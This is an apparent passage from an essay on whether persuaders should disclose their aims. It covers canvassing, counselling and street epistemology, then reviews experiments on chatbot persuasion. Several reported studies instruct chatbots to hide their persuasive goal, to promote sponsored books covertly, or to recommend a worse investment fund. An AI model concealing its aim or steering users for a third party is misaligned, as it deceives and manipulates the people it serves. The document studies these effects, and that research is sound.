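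The New Conversation Initiative, which helped develop the script for the immigration trial, describes the method more warmly, as creating "mutual understanding grounded in lived experience". Its description, reproduced by Commons Library, also says that people's experience leads them away from prejudice and towards "a willingness to consider progressive solutions". Although both people may share stories, the canvasser hopes to change the voter's views in one particular direction. Kalla and Broockman say explicitly that the canvassers wanted voters to end by saying aloud things that contradicted the hostile views they had expressed earlier.

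Deep canvassers can fairly say that they don't keep their aim secret. SAVE, the Miami organisation that took part in the 2015 trial, writes in *prejudice reduction program* that it set out to reduce the biases behind campaigns against LGBTQ people. Commons Library links to scripts and a recording of a real conversation. But publishing a script online doesn't inform the person at the door, who has no reason to look it up before answering.

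Ordinary voters may come to recognise the method anyway. Kalla and Broockman suggest that if both sides of an issue used it, the effects on policy views might cancel out while tolerance of opponents grew. If Frank had already had three such visits that year, he would know what was coming when Dana asked who had helped him, even if she didn't say why she was asking.

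## Do motivational interviewers and street epistemologists state their aim?

Dana's campaign decided what Frank should think about the shelter before she knocked on his door. Motivational interviewers and street epistemologists try to leave more of that decision to the other person, so it is less obvious what they would have to disclose. But they still choose which answers to follow up on, and the other person may not notice that they are doing so.

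### How a counsellor steers

*Using motivational interviewing to facilitate death talk in end-of-life care* (Black and Helgason, 2018) describes four overlapping stages of a session, following Miller and Rollnick's textbook. The counsellor and client first build a working relationship, then settle on a focus, which may be a particular change, such as drinking less, or only a decision, such as which treatment to have. The counsellor then draws out the client's own reasons for change and, if the client seems ready, helps them make a plan.

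Most of the steering happens while the counsellor draws out reasons. Suppose a heavy drinker called Martin tells a nurse, "A few beers help me unwind, but I'm useless at work the next day." The nurse could repeat either half, but she says, "Your work matters to you, and the drinking gets in the way," and asks him to tell her more. If he brings up unwinding again, she doesn't argue, but she doesn't ask for more reasons to keep drinking either. Martin spends most of the 20-minute session making the case for cutting down.

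*From Persuasion to Partnership* (Gates, Phythian and Britt, 2026), a review of vets' use of motivational interviewing, describes two explanations researchers have proposed for why the method might change what people do. One is that people come to believe what they hear themselves say. The other is that an empathetic counsellor makes them more open to change, regardless of exactly what they say. The review describes a Swedish study in which farmers expressed 1.6 times more "change talk" with moderately skilled vets than with untrained ones.

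The nurse selects from Martin's reasons in the hope that he will drink less, so for the purposes of disclosure she intends to persuade him, although Miller and Rollnick don't count this as persuasion.

Martin probably knows what his interviewer hopes for, especially if he came to the clinic about his drinking. He is less likely to know that she is choosing which of his remarks to repeat. Interviewers do ask permission before offering information or an opinion, but that permission does not cover repeating a client's remarks selectively. If a client refuses permission, Gates and colleagues suggest using the refusal to explore why he is reluctant to engage with the topic.

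### Is selective listening manipulative?

William Miller, who developed motivational interviewing, took up this objection in a paper on the method's ethics, *Motivational Interviewing* (1994). He observed that the question of motivation typically comes up when a therapist sees a need for change and the client doesn't. He presented the method as a middle way between passivity and coercion, in which the therapist brings out the conflict between the client's behaviour and something the client values more.

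According to Miller's analysis, people who call this manipulative could mean that it changes behaviour, that it does so in people who weren't seeking change, or that it may work in ways those people can't readily see. The first objection is weak, since good advice changes behaviour too. If the nurse tells Martin her aim and he agrees to talk, she has largely answered the worry that he never sought change. To answer the worry that he can't see how it works, she would also have to explain how she listens.

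She could tell Martin what she was doing without undermining the method, if Miller and Rollnick are right about why it works. They argue that it can work only if the change fits the client's own goals or values. Martin would still care about his job after learning why she kept asking about it.

Black and Helgason are less sure, because they think reinforcing any remark may influence behaviour, even if the remark doesn't express a deeply held value. If so, Martin might cut down because the nurse never let him weigh what he would lose. Many clients don't change, which shows that the method doesn't manipulate everyone, but those who do change may still not be acting on their own values.

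A counsellor could avoid steering by exploring both sides equally, a stance known as equipoise. But Miller and the psychologist Gary Rose have argued that doing this with ambivalent clients would probably hinder change. Staying neutral is also difficult, because responding slightly more warmly to one answer can steer the client. Black and Helgason suggest that equipoise leaves less room for error than ordinary motivational interviewing.

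Black and Helgason's own case concerns dying patients who haven't told their families how ill they are. Relatives who are unprepared for a death tend to have more depression and anxiety afterwards, so a hospital might want its staff to encourage patients to talk. Black and Helgason conclude that staff may steer patients towards talking if they are open about their aims and methods and get the patients' consent. They aren't certain that consent would excuse any manipulation that remained. But a patient who knows about the steering is at least better off than one whose counsellor promised to be neutral and wasn't.

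That is a good argument for disclosing an aim even when the counsellor would like to be neutral. A nurse may be unable to keep a promise not to influence the decision, but she can truthfully say, "I think it would help your wife to know."

Disclosure matters more when the counsellor has something to gain. In their review, Gates and colleagues point out that some vets' pay depends on the revenue they bring in, and that some corporate practices set revenue targets. A vet in this position could gently draw out an owner's reasons for choosing an expensive operation. Gates and colleagues recommend that a vet whose preference differs from the owner's either follow the owner's lead, as long as the animal's welfare allows it, or be open about the difference. They also ask vets to be clear about where they are guiding a conversation "at least in their own reflective practice", but an owner can't allow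 for the vet's preference without being told about it.

### When a family did not ask for help

Martin would benefit from drinking less, but steering people is harder to justify when somebody else benefits, as when a hospital asks a family to donate a dead relative's organs. In *Would it be ethical to use motivational interviewing to increase family consent*, Black and Forsberg (2014) considered using the method in these conversations and expected a modest but significant rise in consent. They could not guarantee that nobody would use it manipulatively, but still judged it permissible and proposed trials in countries where the public widely supports donation.

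The family has not come for counselling and may not have a settled view on donation, even an ambivalent one. Suppose a woman says of her brother, "He gave blood every year, but I can't bear to think of them cutting him open." A requester who wants consent replies, "Helping people was important to him." This may remind her of what her brother would have wanted, but the requester has ignored what she said about surgery. She may be too distressed to raise it again, and she can't change her decision after the operation.

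Widespread public support makes it more likely that the requester is steering a family towards something it values, but it doesn't show what a particular family values. Black and Helgason report Black and Forsberg's point that it may be hard to tell whether the method has manipulated a person if you don't know their values beforehand.

Zuckoff and Dew (2012), in *Research on MI in Equipoise*, reached a different conclusion about living donors. They worked with people who had agreed to donate an organ but still had doubts, which predict worse physical and psychological outcomes after surgery. They held that the counsellor must be equally content whether the person becomes more committed or backs out. The difference from the family's case may be that a living donor risks his own health. But a grieving relative can also be harmed by a decision she later regrets, so the requester should at least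 tell her, "I hope you'll agree to donation, and it's your decision."

### From creating atheists to examining reasons

Peter Boghossian stated an aim in the title of his book, *A Manual for Creating Atheists*. According to the Street Epistemology website, the book encouraged readers to see faith as "pretending to know things you don't know" and believers as victims in need of an intervention. But Boghossian also wrote that the core of the intervention was "not changing beliefs, but changing the way people form beliefs".

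These aims fit together if the questioner is sure that better reasoning leads to atheism. He can then truthfully say that he only wants people to reason well, while hoping they will lose their faith.

His followers have since moved away from this. The website rates the charge of "atheist evangelism" as mostly true of 2013 and 2014 but mostly false since 2017. The Street Epistemology Facebook group's *The Complete Street Epistemology Guide* (2018) drops the comparison of faith to a virus and the idea of an intervention. It tells practitioners to promote good ways of forming beliefs instead of particular beliefs, and to be willing to revise their own beliefs.

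However, the same guide especially recommends the method for claims about things like miracles, life after death and conspiracies. It also keeps Boghossian's advice to "sow seeds of doubt". Someone who mainly questions beliefs he finds implausible will probably lower people's confidence more often than he raises it, even if he sincerely says his aim is to encourage reflection.

Street Epistemology currently advises practitioners to reveal their goals and obtain informed consent. It lists "Hiding your goals" among the things that can make a conversation manipulative, along with revealing some goals while intentionally hiding others. It concedes, though, that nobody may be able to disclose everything the other person would find relevant. In a lesson on ethics, Street Epistemology (2026) tells practitioners to be "truthful about your intentions" and to ask themselves whether they would be comfortable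 if someone used the method on them.

It is less clear which intentions street epistemologists should mention. The website's FAQ describes the method as "not about changing minds", but a lesson on goals from Street Epistemology (2026) includes persuasion as an optional aim, in the sense of helping people find reasons for themselves, without pressure.

Suppose Lena stops a man who believes in karma and says, "I'd like to explore how people decide what's true. Is that all right?" If she only wants to understand and examine his reasons, she has told him what he needs to know. If she also hopes he will stop believing in karma, she has hidden one of her goals, which the guidance warns against. She could disclose it by adding, "I don't believe in karma myself, and I'd be pleased if you came to doubt it."

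Practitioners have a reason not to state their aim. A handout for beginners, Perth Skeptics' *The Art of Asking Questions* (2019), tells them to ask for consent to examine a claim but to keep their own position as neutral as possible to avoid biasing the answers. The website also advises holding back one's views during the questions, but warns against refusing to share them when asked. Neutrality makes sense for a questioner who wants to learn what someone thinks, but if she hopes to change his mind, her silence may also keep him from noticing that she questions only one side.

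### What the other person knows

The table compares the two methods as their guidance describes them and as a client or passer-by might experience them.

| | Motivational interviewing | Street epistemology |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | Counsellor and client agree on a focus, but a clinic or hospital may already have one in mind | The questioner proposes to examine reasons, and the other person supplies the belief |
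| Does the person know the goal? | Usually, at a clinic for drinking or smoking; a grieving family may not | They should, if the questioner follows current guidance, but they may not know of a hope to persuade |
| Does the person know the technique? | They hear the questions and summaries, but may not notice which remarks the counsellor leaves out | They can see that the questions test their confidence, but may not foresee where the questions lead |

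A street epistemologist's technique is easier to notice because it takes the form of a test. The Street Epistemology website acknowledges that people who have watched several conversations may start to predict where the next one is heading. If someone minds that all the questions go one way, the website suggests that practitioners offer to answer questions about one of their own beliefs. Someone who accepted would see how the method works by using it on the practitioner.

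### Does it still work when people know?

Some of the evidence on motivational interviewing comes from people who almost certainly knew its aim. Gates and colleagues describe a three-year randomised trial in which dog owners received telephone consultations about caring for their dogs' teeth at home. One group had motivational interviewing, another had ordinary advice, and a third was a control. Owners in the interviewing group brushed their dogs' teeth more often than those in the control group, and their dogs had less plaque.

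A dog owner who gets a call about dental care can guess that the caller wants him to brush his dog's teeth. The trial therefore suggests that the method can have some effect when the aim is obvious. It can't show how much of the effect remains, because no group had the same conversation with the aim concealed.

The interviewing group did no better than the advice group on most measures, so simply telling owners what to do may have been about as effective, though the trial doesn't establish that the two approaches were equally effective. One counsellor conducted all the consultations, and it is unclear whether that counsellor met the usual standard for motivational interviewing.

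A client can know the aim without knowing the technique. The nurse could tell Martin, "I'll mostly repeat your reasons for cutting down, because hearing yourself say them may help." Martin might then raise the other side himself, reminding her how much he enjoys an evening with his friends. If his job still seemed more important to him, the explanation would have done little to weaken the effect. But the effect should shrink if it depended on his not noticing what she left out. A trial could randomly assign clients to hear that explanation, but Black and Helgason mention no such trial in their summary of the evidence.

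They also don't report separate results for clients whom a court has ordered to attend, who know from the start what the court wants. Good results with such clients would need careful interpretation, because a man who could go to prison if he keeps drinking has a reason to cut down that has nothing to do with counselling, and a reason to say he has cut down when he hasn't. Researchers would have to compare these clients with others under the same threat who received different counselling, and check their accounts against blood tests or similar measures.

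There are still no studies of street epistemology itself, but researchers could randomly assign passers-by to hear one of Lena's two openings or to talk about something else. They would have to record confidence ratings and, without knowing which opening each person had heard, judge the quality of people's reasons before and after the talk.

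## What happens when people are told a chatbot is trying to persuade them?

In a July 2026 experiment, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr randomly varied whether people were told a chatbot's aim. Nobody seems to have done this with a canvasser, a counsellor or a street epistemologist. Chatbots suit such experiments because one program can talk with hundreds of people under the same instructions while researchers change only what people read about it. Support for the chatbot's side rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no card about the chatbot, 13.1 among those whose card disclosed its identity, and 6.3 among those whose card also disclosed its aim and instructions.

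### Sixty policies and one set of instructions

Each participant rated one policy, picked at random from a list of 60, and then exchanged two to six rounds of messages with the chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra. The researchers told the chatbot to act as "a canvasser who specializes in information-based persuasion". It had to lead with the strongest evidence, offer facts the participant probably hadn't heard, cite studies and experts, and build a logical case instead of appealing to emotion.

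The chatbot supplied facts, unlike Dana, the canvasser who asks questions and tells a story about her brother. The experiment shows how much disclosure reduced the persuasiveness of a chatbot that used facts. The reduction might be larger or smaller for one that listened and told stories.

After adjusting for people's starting opinions, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated that the longer card reduced the chatbot's effect by 6.8 points compared with no card (95% interval 4.4 to 9.2). If we take the effect without a card as 12.6 points, the chatbot probably kept between 27% and 65% of its effect, with about half as the best single estimate. The study had no group without a conversation, so any general drift in opinion would make the true share a little lower.

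The identity card made a difference of less than 0.1 points. When the researchers asked people at the end whom they had talked with, at least 98% in every group said an AI chatbot, including the group that saw no card. Nearly 30% of that group falsely remembered seeing an AI label.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose the 60 policies from 688 British policy positions on which Hackenburg and colleagues had tested chatbots in an earlier study. They took four from each of 15 policy areas, favouring those on which persuasion had worked well, so that there would be an effect for disclosure to reduce. The 12.6-point effect is therefore probably larger than such a chatbot would achieve on an average issue. The longer card reduced persuasion by similar amounts in the more persuadable half of the list (7.6 points) and the less persuadable half (6.2), so the choice of issues may matter less for the share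 of persuasion retained.

### How people reacted to the longer card

The table compares people who saw the longer card with people who saw the identity card.

| What participants reported | Scale | Difference with the longer card |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness that the chatbot was trying to persuade them | 1 to 7 | +0.71 |
| Feeling that it tried to manipulate them | 1 to 7 | +0.62 |
| Counterarguing | 1 to 7 | +0.49 |
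| Anger | 1 to 7 | +0.13 (could be due to chance) |
| Warmth towards the chatbot | 0 to 100 | −5.0 |
| Acceptance of the campaign's methods | 1 to 7 | −0.34 |
| Support for penalties against the campaign | 1 to 7 | +0.35 |

Average anger stayed below 2 out of 7 in every group, which counts against reactance as the main explanation, at least in its emotional form. In the transcripts, people who saw the longer card argued back more often, with 15.5% writing something like "I disagree" or "not convinced", compared with about 7% in each of the other groups. They also sent slightly more messages than people who saw no card (3.4 against 3.0), so people leaving early does not explain why the chatbot did worse.

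Of the 1,025 people who reached one of the cards, only five left while it was on the screen, four of them at the longer card. But these were paid participants who would have lost their fee by leaving, unlike Frank, who loses nothing by closing his door.

People who counterargue more are not necessarily doing so in a biased way. The researchers asked whether people had looked for flaws in the chatbot's arguments, argued against them in their heads, or thought of information that contradicted them. A fair-minded listener might do all of this on learning that a speaker had an agenda. People also had some reason to be careful, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr report that when Hackenburg and colleagues gave the same kind of fact-heavy instructions to an earlier model, GPT-4o, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The published results do not show whether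 the longer card improved people's judgement, by making them doubt false claims more than true ones, or only made them harder to persuade, by making them doubt both equally.

Another explanation is possible, because people reported their counterarguing after they had given their final opinion. Someone whose opinion had not changed might have reported counterarguing as a way to explain why.

Opponents of the policy reported more anger and counterarguing than supporters, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no significant sign that the longer card widened the gap, as one might expect from forewarning experiments that found the most resistance among people with something to defend. This gives Dana limited reassurance, because they tested for a wider gap in anger and counterarguing but not in opinion change. Their estimates are also imprecise enough that the card could have provoked nearly twice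 as much extra counterarguing in a firm opponent as in someone in the middle.

The campaign's reputation also suffered. The longer card revealed both the campaign's aim and its secrecy, so the secrecy may have hurt its reputation more than the aim did.

### Which part of the card mattered?

The longer card also quoted the instruction "Do NOT tell the user that your goal is to persuade them", and revealing the aim may not explain all of the drop in persuasion. The researchers presented the conversation to everyone as outreach from "a campaign promoting this policy", and the chatbot started arguing in its first message. People who saw no card already scored about 4.6 out of 7 on awareness that it was trying to persuade them. The longer card raised this score by only about 0.6, yet it halved the chatbot's persuasive effect. Knowing the aim beforehand may matter much more than noticing it during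 the conversation, as the forewarning experiments on preparation time suggest. Or people may have reacted mainly to the instruction to conceal, since a speaker told to hide one thing might be misleading them about others.

If the card made the chatbot less persuasive mainly by revealing concealment, Dana's sentence should hurt her less, because "I hope to change your mind about this" reveals an aim but no plan to hide it. Researchers could test this by giving one group a card that says only "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", and removing the instruction to conceal from the chatbot that another group talks with. Until someone does this, 0.5 is an estimate for a chatbot exposed by a third party, and only a rough guide for a persuader who is open from the start.

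The prominence of the card and banner probably increased the loss. Even so, only 79% of people who saw them remembered the disclosure at the end. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr calculated that if the card had no effect on people who would not remember it, it reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by 8.6 points among those who would, leaving about 0.35 of that effect. The assumption is doubtful, because people can react to a warning and then forget it. The researchers also note that the disclosure's effect may weaken as people get used to such notices.

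### Does it matter that the speaker is an AI?

Perhaps the identity card changed nothing because everyone already knew what it disclosed. Readers of a written message know less about who wrote it. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing about the author.

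Among people who saw no label, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. The AI label was therefore new information to most readers, and nearly 95% of those who saw it believed it. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average, and Gallegos and colleagues found almost no difference between the AI label and no label (0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 2.0). Messages labeled as AI-written raised support by 1 point less than those labeled as human-written, which could easily be due to chance, though the gap was about 3 points among older people.

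The messages relied on evidence and expert opinion, and the researchers deliberately chose policies on which few people had firm views. Readers may not care whether a person or an AI reports a study's result. Labeling a moving personal story as AI-written might reduce its persuasiveness more, because the AI could not have lived through it.

Studies of conversations have given mixed results. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), 955 people named a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief that they held, and GPT-4o argued against it in a short chat. The researchers told some participants that they were talking with an AI and others that it was an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between participants told "AI" and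 those told "expert".

In their comments afterwards, 45% of the people told they were talking with an "expert" clearly wrote as though they had talked with a human, while 21% suspected an AI. Boissin and colleagues still found no difference when they left out those who disbelieved the description.

In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) found that a chatbot was less persuasive when people knew it was an AI. They had people discuss a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 with the chatbot, and expected the AI label to make it more persuasive because people might feel less judged by a machine. Compared with a control group, confidence in the theory fell by 7.9 points among people who knew they were talking with an AI and by 13.8 points among those who believed they were talking with a human. People who knew it was an AI also thought it less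 neutral, which statistically accounted for part of the difference.

People who were told the truth, that they were talking to an AI, were persuaded 57% as much as people who were told that their partner was human. Because this compares the truth with a lie rather than with silence, adding a label to a chatbot would not necessarily reduce its persuasiveness that much. The researchers also excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, apparently about a third of that group. These may have been the more sceptical people, and their counterparts in the AI group were not excluded. If none of the 87 had changed their minds at all, the average fall in the whole "human" group would have been about 9 points instead of 13, compared with 7 in the AI group. The true difference between the groups is probably larger than this gap of about 2 points, but it may be smaller than the published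 one.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models (2024)* reviews some earlier experiments which found that people judged an argument less persuasive when they believed an AI had written it. That is a different outcome from a change in opinion, since someone can rate an argument poorly and still move towards its conclusion. Gallegos and colleagues note that ratings of a political message's quality do not necessarily match its effect on opinion.

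### Warnings about bias, tailoring and AI in general

People can be warned which way a chatbot leans politically without being told that it is trying to persuade them. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one view that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control has the benefits its supporters claim or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant had three rounds of conversation with ChatGPT, which was instructed to argue truthfully for the economists' view.

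Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources from the party they opposed. A stronger version of the warning added a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party. On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points without a warning, 0.93 with the lighter warning and 0.86 with the stronger one. The lighter warning therefore left about 78% of the unwarned effect, and the stronger one about 72%.

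Another group read about AI bias in general, without learning which side it favoured, and about AI companies' efforts to correct it. The chatbot persuaded this group significantly more than it persuaded people who had read that it was biased against their party. General suspicion of AI may therefore matter less than suspicion that the AI favours the other party.

As in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who read the strongest warning stayed in the conversation. They wrote and argued more. It isn't clear that their resistance was sensible. Democrats were told that the model leaned Republican and Republicans that it leaned Democratic, so at least one group was almost certainly misinformed, and the chatbot was defending a view that most economists share. Dana might lose some of Frank's trust in the same way if he wrongly guessed that she worked for a party he disliked.

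Other warnings tell people which technique is being used on them. Political microtargeting means choosing or writing adverts to suit viewers' personal traits. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) showed people real political adverts from Facebook, some of which matched their personality. On half of the matching adverts, a popup warning covered the text until the reader closed it. The final version of the warning began, "This advertisement appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you."

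In three studies with 666, 432 and 669 participants, people rated the matching adverts as more persuasive than the others, and the popup made no meaningful difference. The researchers calculated that each study had at least a 94% chance of detecting a 5% reduction.

These results are weaker evidence against warnings than they appear. Participants rated how persuasive the adverts seemed, but nobody measured whether the adverts changed their opinions. Each person also saw adverts with and without the popup, after reading that it would appear on only some of the targeted ones. If that explanation made people wary of every advert, the comparison would miss the effect. An earlier pilot study by Carrella and colleagues compared separate groups and also found no significant reduction, but it had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting the small effect they were looking for.

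The popup also left out information that readers would need to respond. People already know that a political advert is trying to persuade them, and learning that its style suits their personality does not make its claims less likely to be true. Similarly, if Frank learned that Dana's group had picked her for his street because she was chatty, he might feel handled, but he would have no new reason to doubt what she said about the shelter.

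In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) taught people how language models come to produce persuasive text, rather than warning them about a particular message. The 274 American participants either watched a video on the history of AI or completed a tutorial in which they played a model in training. In the tutorial, they predicted words, imitated sample answers and chose between replies to earn a reward, and some of the examples involved persuasion or manipulation. Each participant then talked to a chatbot that asked for a donation to charity, tried to get money for no particular cause, or recommended hotels.

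The tutorial lowered the chatbot's odds of success by 42%. A chatbot that persuaded half of the people who watched the video would persuade about 37% of those who did the tutorial. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 4% to 65% for the reduction. Trust in AI fell by a similar amount in both groups, so general distrust probably does not explain the difference. Nobody was told their chatbot's aim, but the result suggests that knowing about persuasion can help people resist it even when the speaker discloses nothing.

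### Books and investment funds

Two experiments on choices seem to contradict the large loss from the longer card. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book to receive from a real catalogue. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
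|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them subtly and hide its intent | 40.7% |

After the warning and labels, the chatbot's persuasion retained (55.5 − 26.8) ÷ (61.2 − 26.8), or 0.83, of the effect it had beyond that of listing the books first. Salvi and colleagues report that the reduction was not statistically significant, but there may still have been one. Going by the published standard errors, the true difference could be anywhere from a loss of 12.5 percentage points to a gain of 1, and the share retained could be from about 0.64 to 1.03. The labels may well have removed a quarter of the chatbot's persuasive effect.

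The labels also seem to have left many people without a clear idea of what the chatbot was doing. After shopping, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books the chatbot had favoured. Those who had seen the warning and labels averaged only 35% on a measure combining both answers. Salvi and colleagues suggest that they may not have connected the labels with the chatbot's advice. When the researchers later explained everything, the share of people who wanted to keep their book instead of taking a dollar fell by about 5 percentage points. The drop was just as large among those who had seen the labels, which suggests that the labels had not told them everything that mattered.

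The chatbot that hid its intent had to promote the books more gently, and it sold fewer of them than the one that promoted them openly under a label. A comparison of openness with concealment should therefore include what the persuader gives up to stay unnoticed.

In the other experiment, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had people pay a fixed sum into an investment fund six times. They could choose between two funds that followed the same invented index. One charged 2 units on every payment and 9% of the final value, and the other charged 6 units and 3%. For someone paying in 45 units, the fund with the smaller charge per payment is better, whatever the market does:

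(45 − 2) × 0.91 = 39.1, against (45 − 6) × 0.97 = 37.8

For someone paying in 100 units, the other fund is better (91.2 against 89.2). Without advice, 64% of investors chose it. The researchers had a chatbot recommend either the better fund or the worse one, chosen at random. When they introduced the chatbot simply as an AI adviser, 87.2% of investors chose correctly if it promoted the better fund and 34.4% if it promoted the worse one, a gap of 52.8 points. Other investors read that the chatbot came from their bank and that the bank would receive a bonus depending on which fund they chose. Among them, 90.0% chose correctly when the chatbot promoted the better fund and 35.2% when it promoted the worse one, a gap of 54.8 points.

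The share retained is therefore about 1.04, and the standard errors suggest a range from roughly 0.86 to 1.21, so a loss as large as the one Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found is very unlikely here. Investors would still have been right to be wary, because those with the bank's chatbot chose correctly 63% of the time, averaged over good and bad advice, which was no better than people who had no advice.

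However, the investors did not know which fund earned the bank its bonus or how large the bonus was, so they had reason to be suspicious but couldn't tell which recommendation to suspect. Someone who can't work out the fees may see no better option than to follow an adviser that sounds as if it can. Human advisers whose commission was disclosed in the same way had less influence, with a gap of 31 points, but no group met human advisers without the disclosure, so we can't tell how much it reduced their influence.

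### Why do the results differ?

The next table gives the share retained in each experiment. For the opinion studies without a control group, it compares changes from before the message or conversation to after it.

| Study | What people learned | Where they saw it | Outcome | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The speaker is an AI | Card and constant banner | Support for a policy | 1.04 |
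| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Also its aim, side, method and instruction to hide the aim | Longer card and constant banner | Support for a policy | 0.50 |
| Gallegos and colleagues | An AI wrote the message | Label on the message | Support for a policy | About 1 |
| Boissin and colleagues | The speaker is an AI, not an "expert" | Introduction to the chat | Confidence in a doubtful belief | No significant difference |
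| Ballot and colleagues | The speaker is an AI, not a human | Introduction to the chat | Confidence in a conspiracy theory | 0.57 |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | The AI favours the other party (stronger warning) | Screen before the chat | Agreement with a misconception | 0.72 |
| Carrella and colleagues | The advert suits the reader's personality | Popup over the advert | Rated persuasiveness | Not computable; no meaningful change |
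| Salvi and colleagues | The chatbot promotes certain books | Warning, then labels on the books | Choice of a book | 0.83 |
| Greubel and colleagues | The bank earns a bonus that depends on the choice | Instructions | Choice of a fund | 1.04 |

Prominence does not explain the pattern. The identity card was as hard to miss as the longer card, and readers had to click to close the microtargeting popup, but neither the identity card nor the popup had much effect.

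Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that a disclosure works when it tells people something they don't already know. That explains the result for their identity card, but not the one in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, where the label was news to most readers and changed nothing. The new information also has to give people a reason to treat the message differently. Learning an author's identity gives them little reason to doubt a statistic, but learning that the author was instructed to change their opinion suggests that somebody chose the statistic to suit one side.

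How much people learn from a warning also depends on what they already assumed. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, argue that experiments rarely measure these assumptions, including whose interests people think a chatbot serves. Someone who treats ChatGPT as a neutral reference learns a lot from a warning about bias, while someone who already thinks it promotes a company's interests learns very little and may have been discounting its claims all along. The average share of the persuasive effect that remains after a warning can hide this difference.

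A better explanation may be that people need to know specifically what the speaker wants from them. The longer card named the position the chatbot would push, and the warnings about political bias named a side. The bank's investors knew only that somebody had an interest. DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment gives this explanation some support, because the warnings that named a side reduced persuasion more than the general message about AI bias did. But the general message also said that AI companies try to correct the bias, and the stronger warning included the photograph, so naming a side may not account for the whole difference.

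The bookshop result is harder to explain this way, because the labels showed exactly which books the chatbot was promoting. Perhaps "Sponsored" is so familiar that people no longer take it to mean that the speaker is trying to persuade them. Shoppers also had less reason to resist than people discussing a policy, who would have to admit they were wrong if they gave way. The researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so these were on average as good as the others, and a reader who liked the description of one lost little by choosing it.

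None of these experiments tests whether disclosure protects opinions but not choices. Each studied only one of the two, and they differed in many other ways. People's choices can respond to what they know about persuasion, since the AI tutorial reduced a chatbot's success at getting donations and hotel bookings. Personal stakes don't obviously explain the difference in results either. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants rated the importance of their issue at only about 43 out of 100 on average, and the longer card still halved the effect.

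The investment experiment would be the easiest to extend. Researchers could tell half of the investors which fund pays the bank its bonus and keep the chatbot and the fees the same. If those investors still followed the chatbot as often as the others did, not knowing which fund paid the bonus would not explain why the chatbot had kept its influence.

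## Could an AI assistant state its aim itself and still change minds?

In the chatbot experiments described so far, people mostly learned about the persuasive aim from cards, labels or instructions that the researchers had written. An assistant could instead announce its aim itself, as Dana does in her second visit to Frank, by writing, "I think this is mistaken and would like to change your mind; here is why." Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's longer card, which halved the chatbot's effect, did tell participants that the chatbot was meant to change their opinions. But it did so by exposing a campaign's hidden instructions, and reading that may be very different from being told by the assistant itself.

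### An exchange about a flu jab

Suppose Frank asks an AI assistant to write a note cancelling his flu vaccination because he thinks last year's jab gave him flu. The assistant could write the note. The table shows what it might write instead.

| What the assistant writes | What Frank learns about its aim |
|---|---|
| "I can write that for you." | Nothing yet, except that he'll get his note whether or not he agrees |
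| "First, I think your reason is mistaken, and I'd like to change your mind about it." | Its side and its intent to persuade |
| "I'm an AI, and the company that built me trains me to correct health claims like this one." | Its identity and where the aim comes from |
| "The injected vaccine contains no live virus, so it can't give you flu." | Nothing new, but he can check the claim |
| "In trials that compared it with salt-water injections, it caused more sore arms but no more fevers or coughs." | Nothing new, but again he can check |
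| "On your side, some people do feel achy for a day or two, and the jab doesn't always prevent flu." | That it isn't giving him only the evidence that suits it |
| "I chose these points because they bear on what happened to you last year." | Part of its technique |
| "Do you still want the note?" | That the decision is his |

The assistant states its aim after Frank has explained his belief but before it argues with him, so he knows which belief it wants to change and can read its evidence with that in mind.

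He still doesn't know the assistant's full instructions or why it is so polite, and even its developers couldn't list every way training has shaped its style. He also has to take its word for where the aim comes from.

Frank needs to know what result the assistant's developers trained it, or somebody else instructed it, to bring about, whether or not a computer program can really want anything. If a vaccine manufacturer were paying for the conversation, "I'd like to change your mind" would be true in a sense but would leave out the most important fact, which is who was paying.

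A rapport-based assistant could be just as open. It might write, "I suspect you caught something else that week, so I'd like to ask what you were doing before you fell ill." Frank might then remember that he'd spent two days with a grandson who had a bad cough. He would know why the assistant asked, but the memory would be his own, and he could judge how much it explains.

### What may not carry over from the campaign's card

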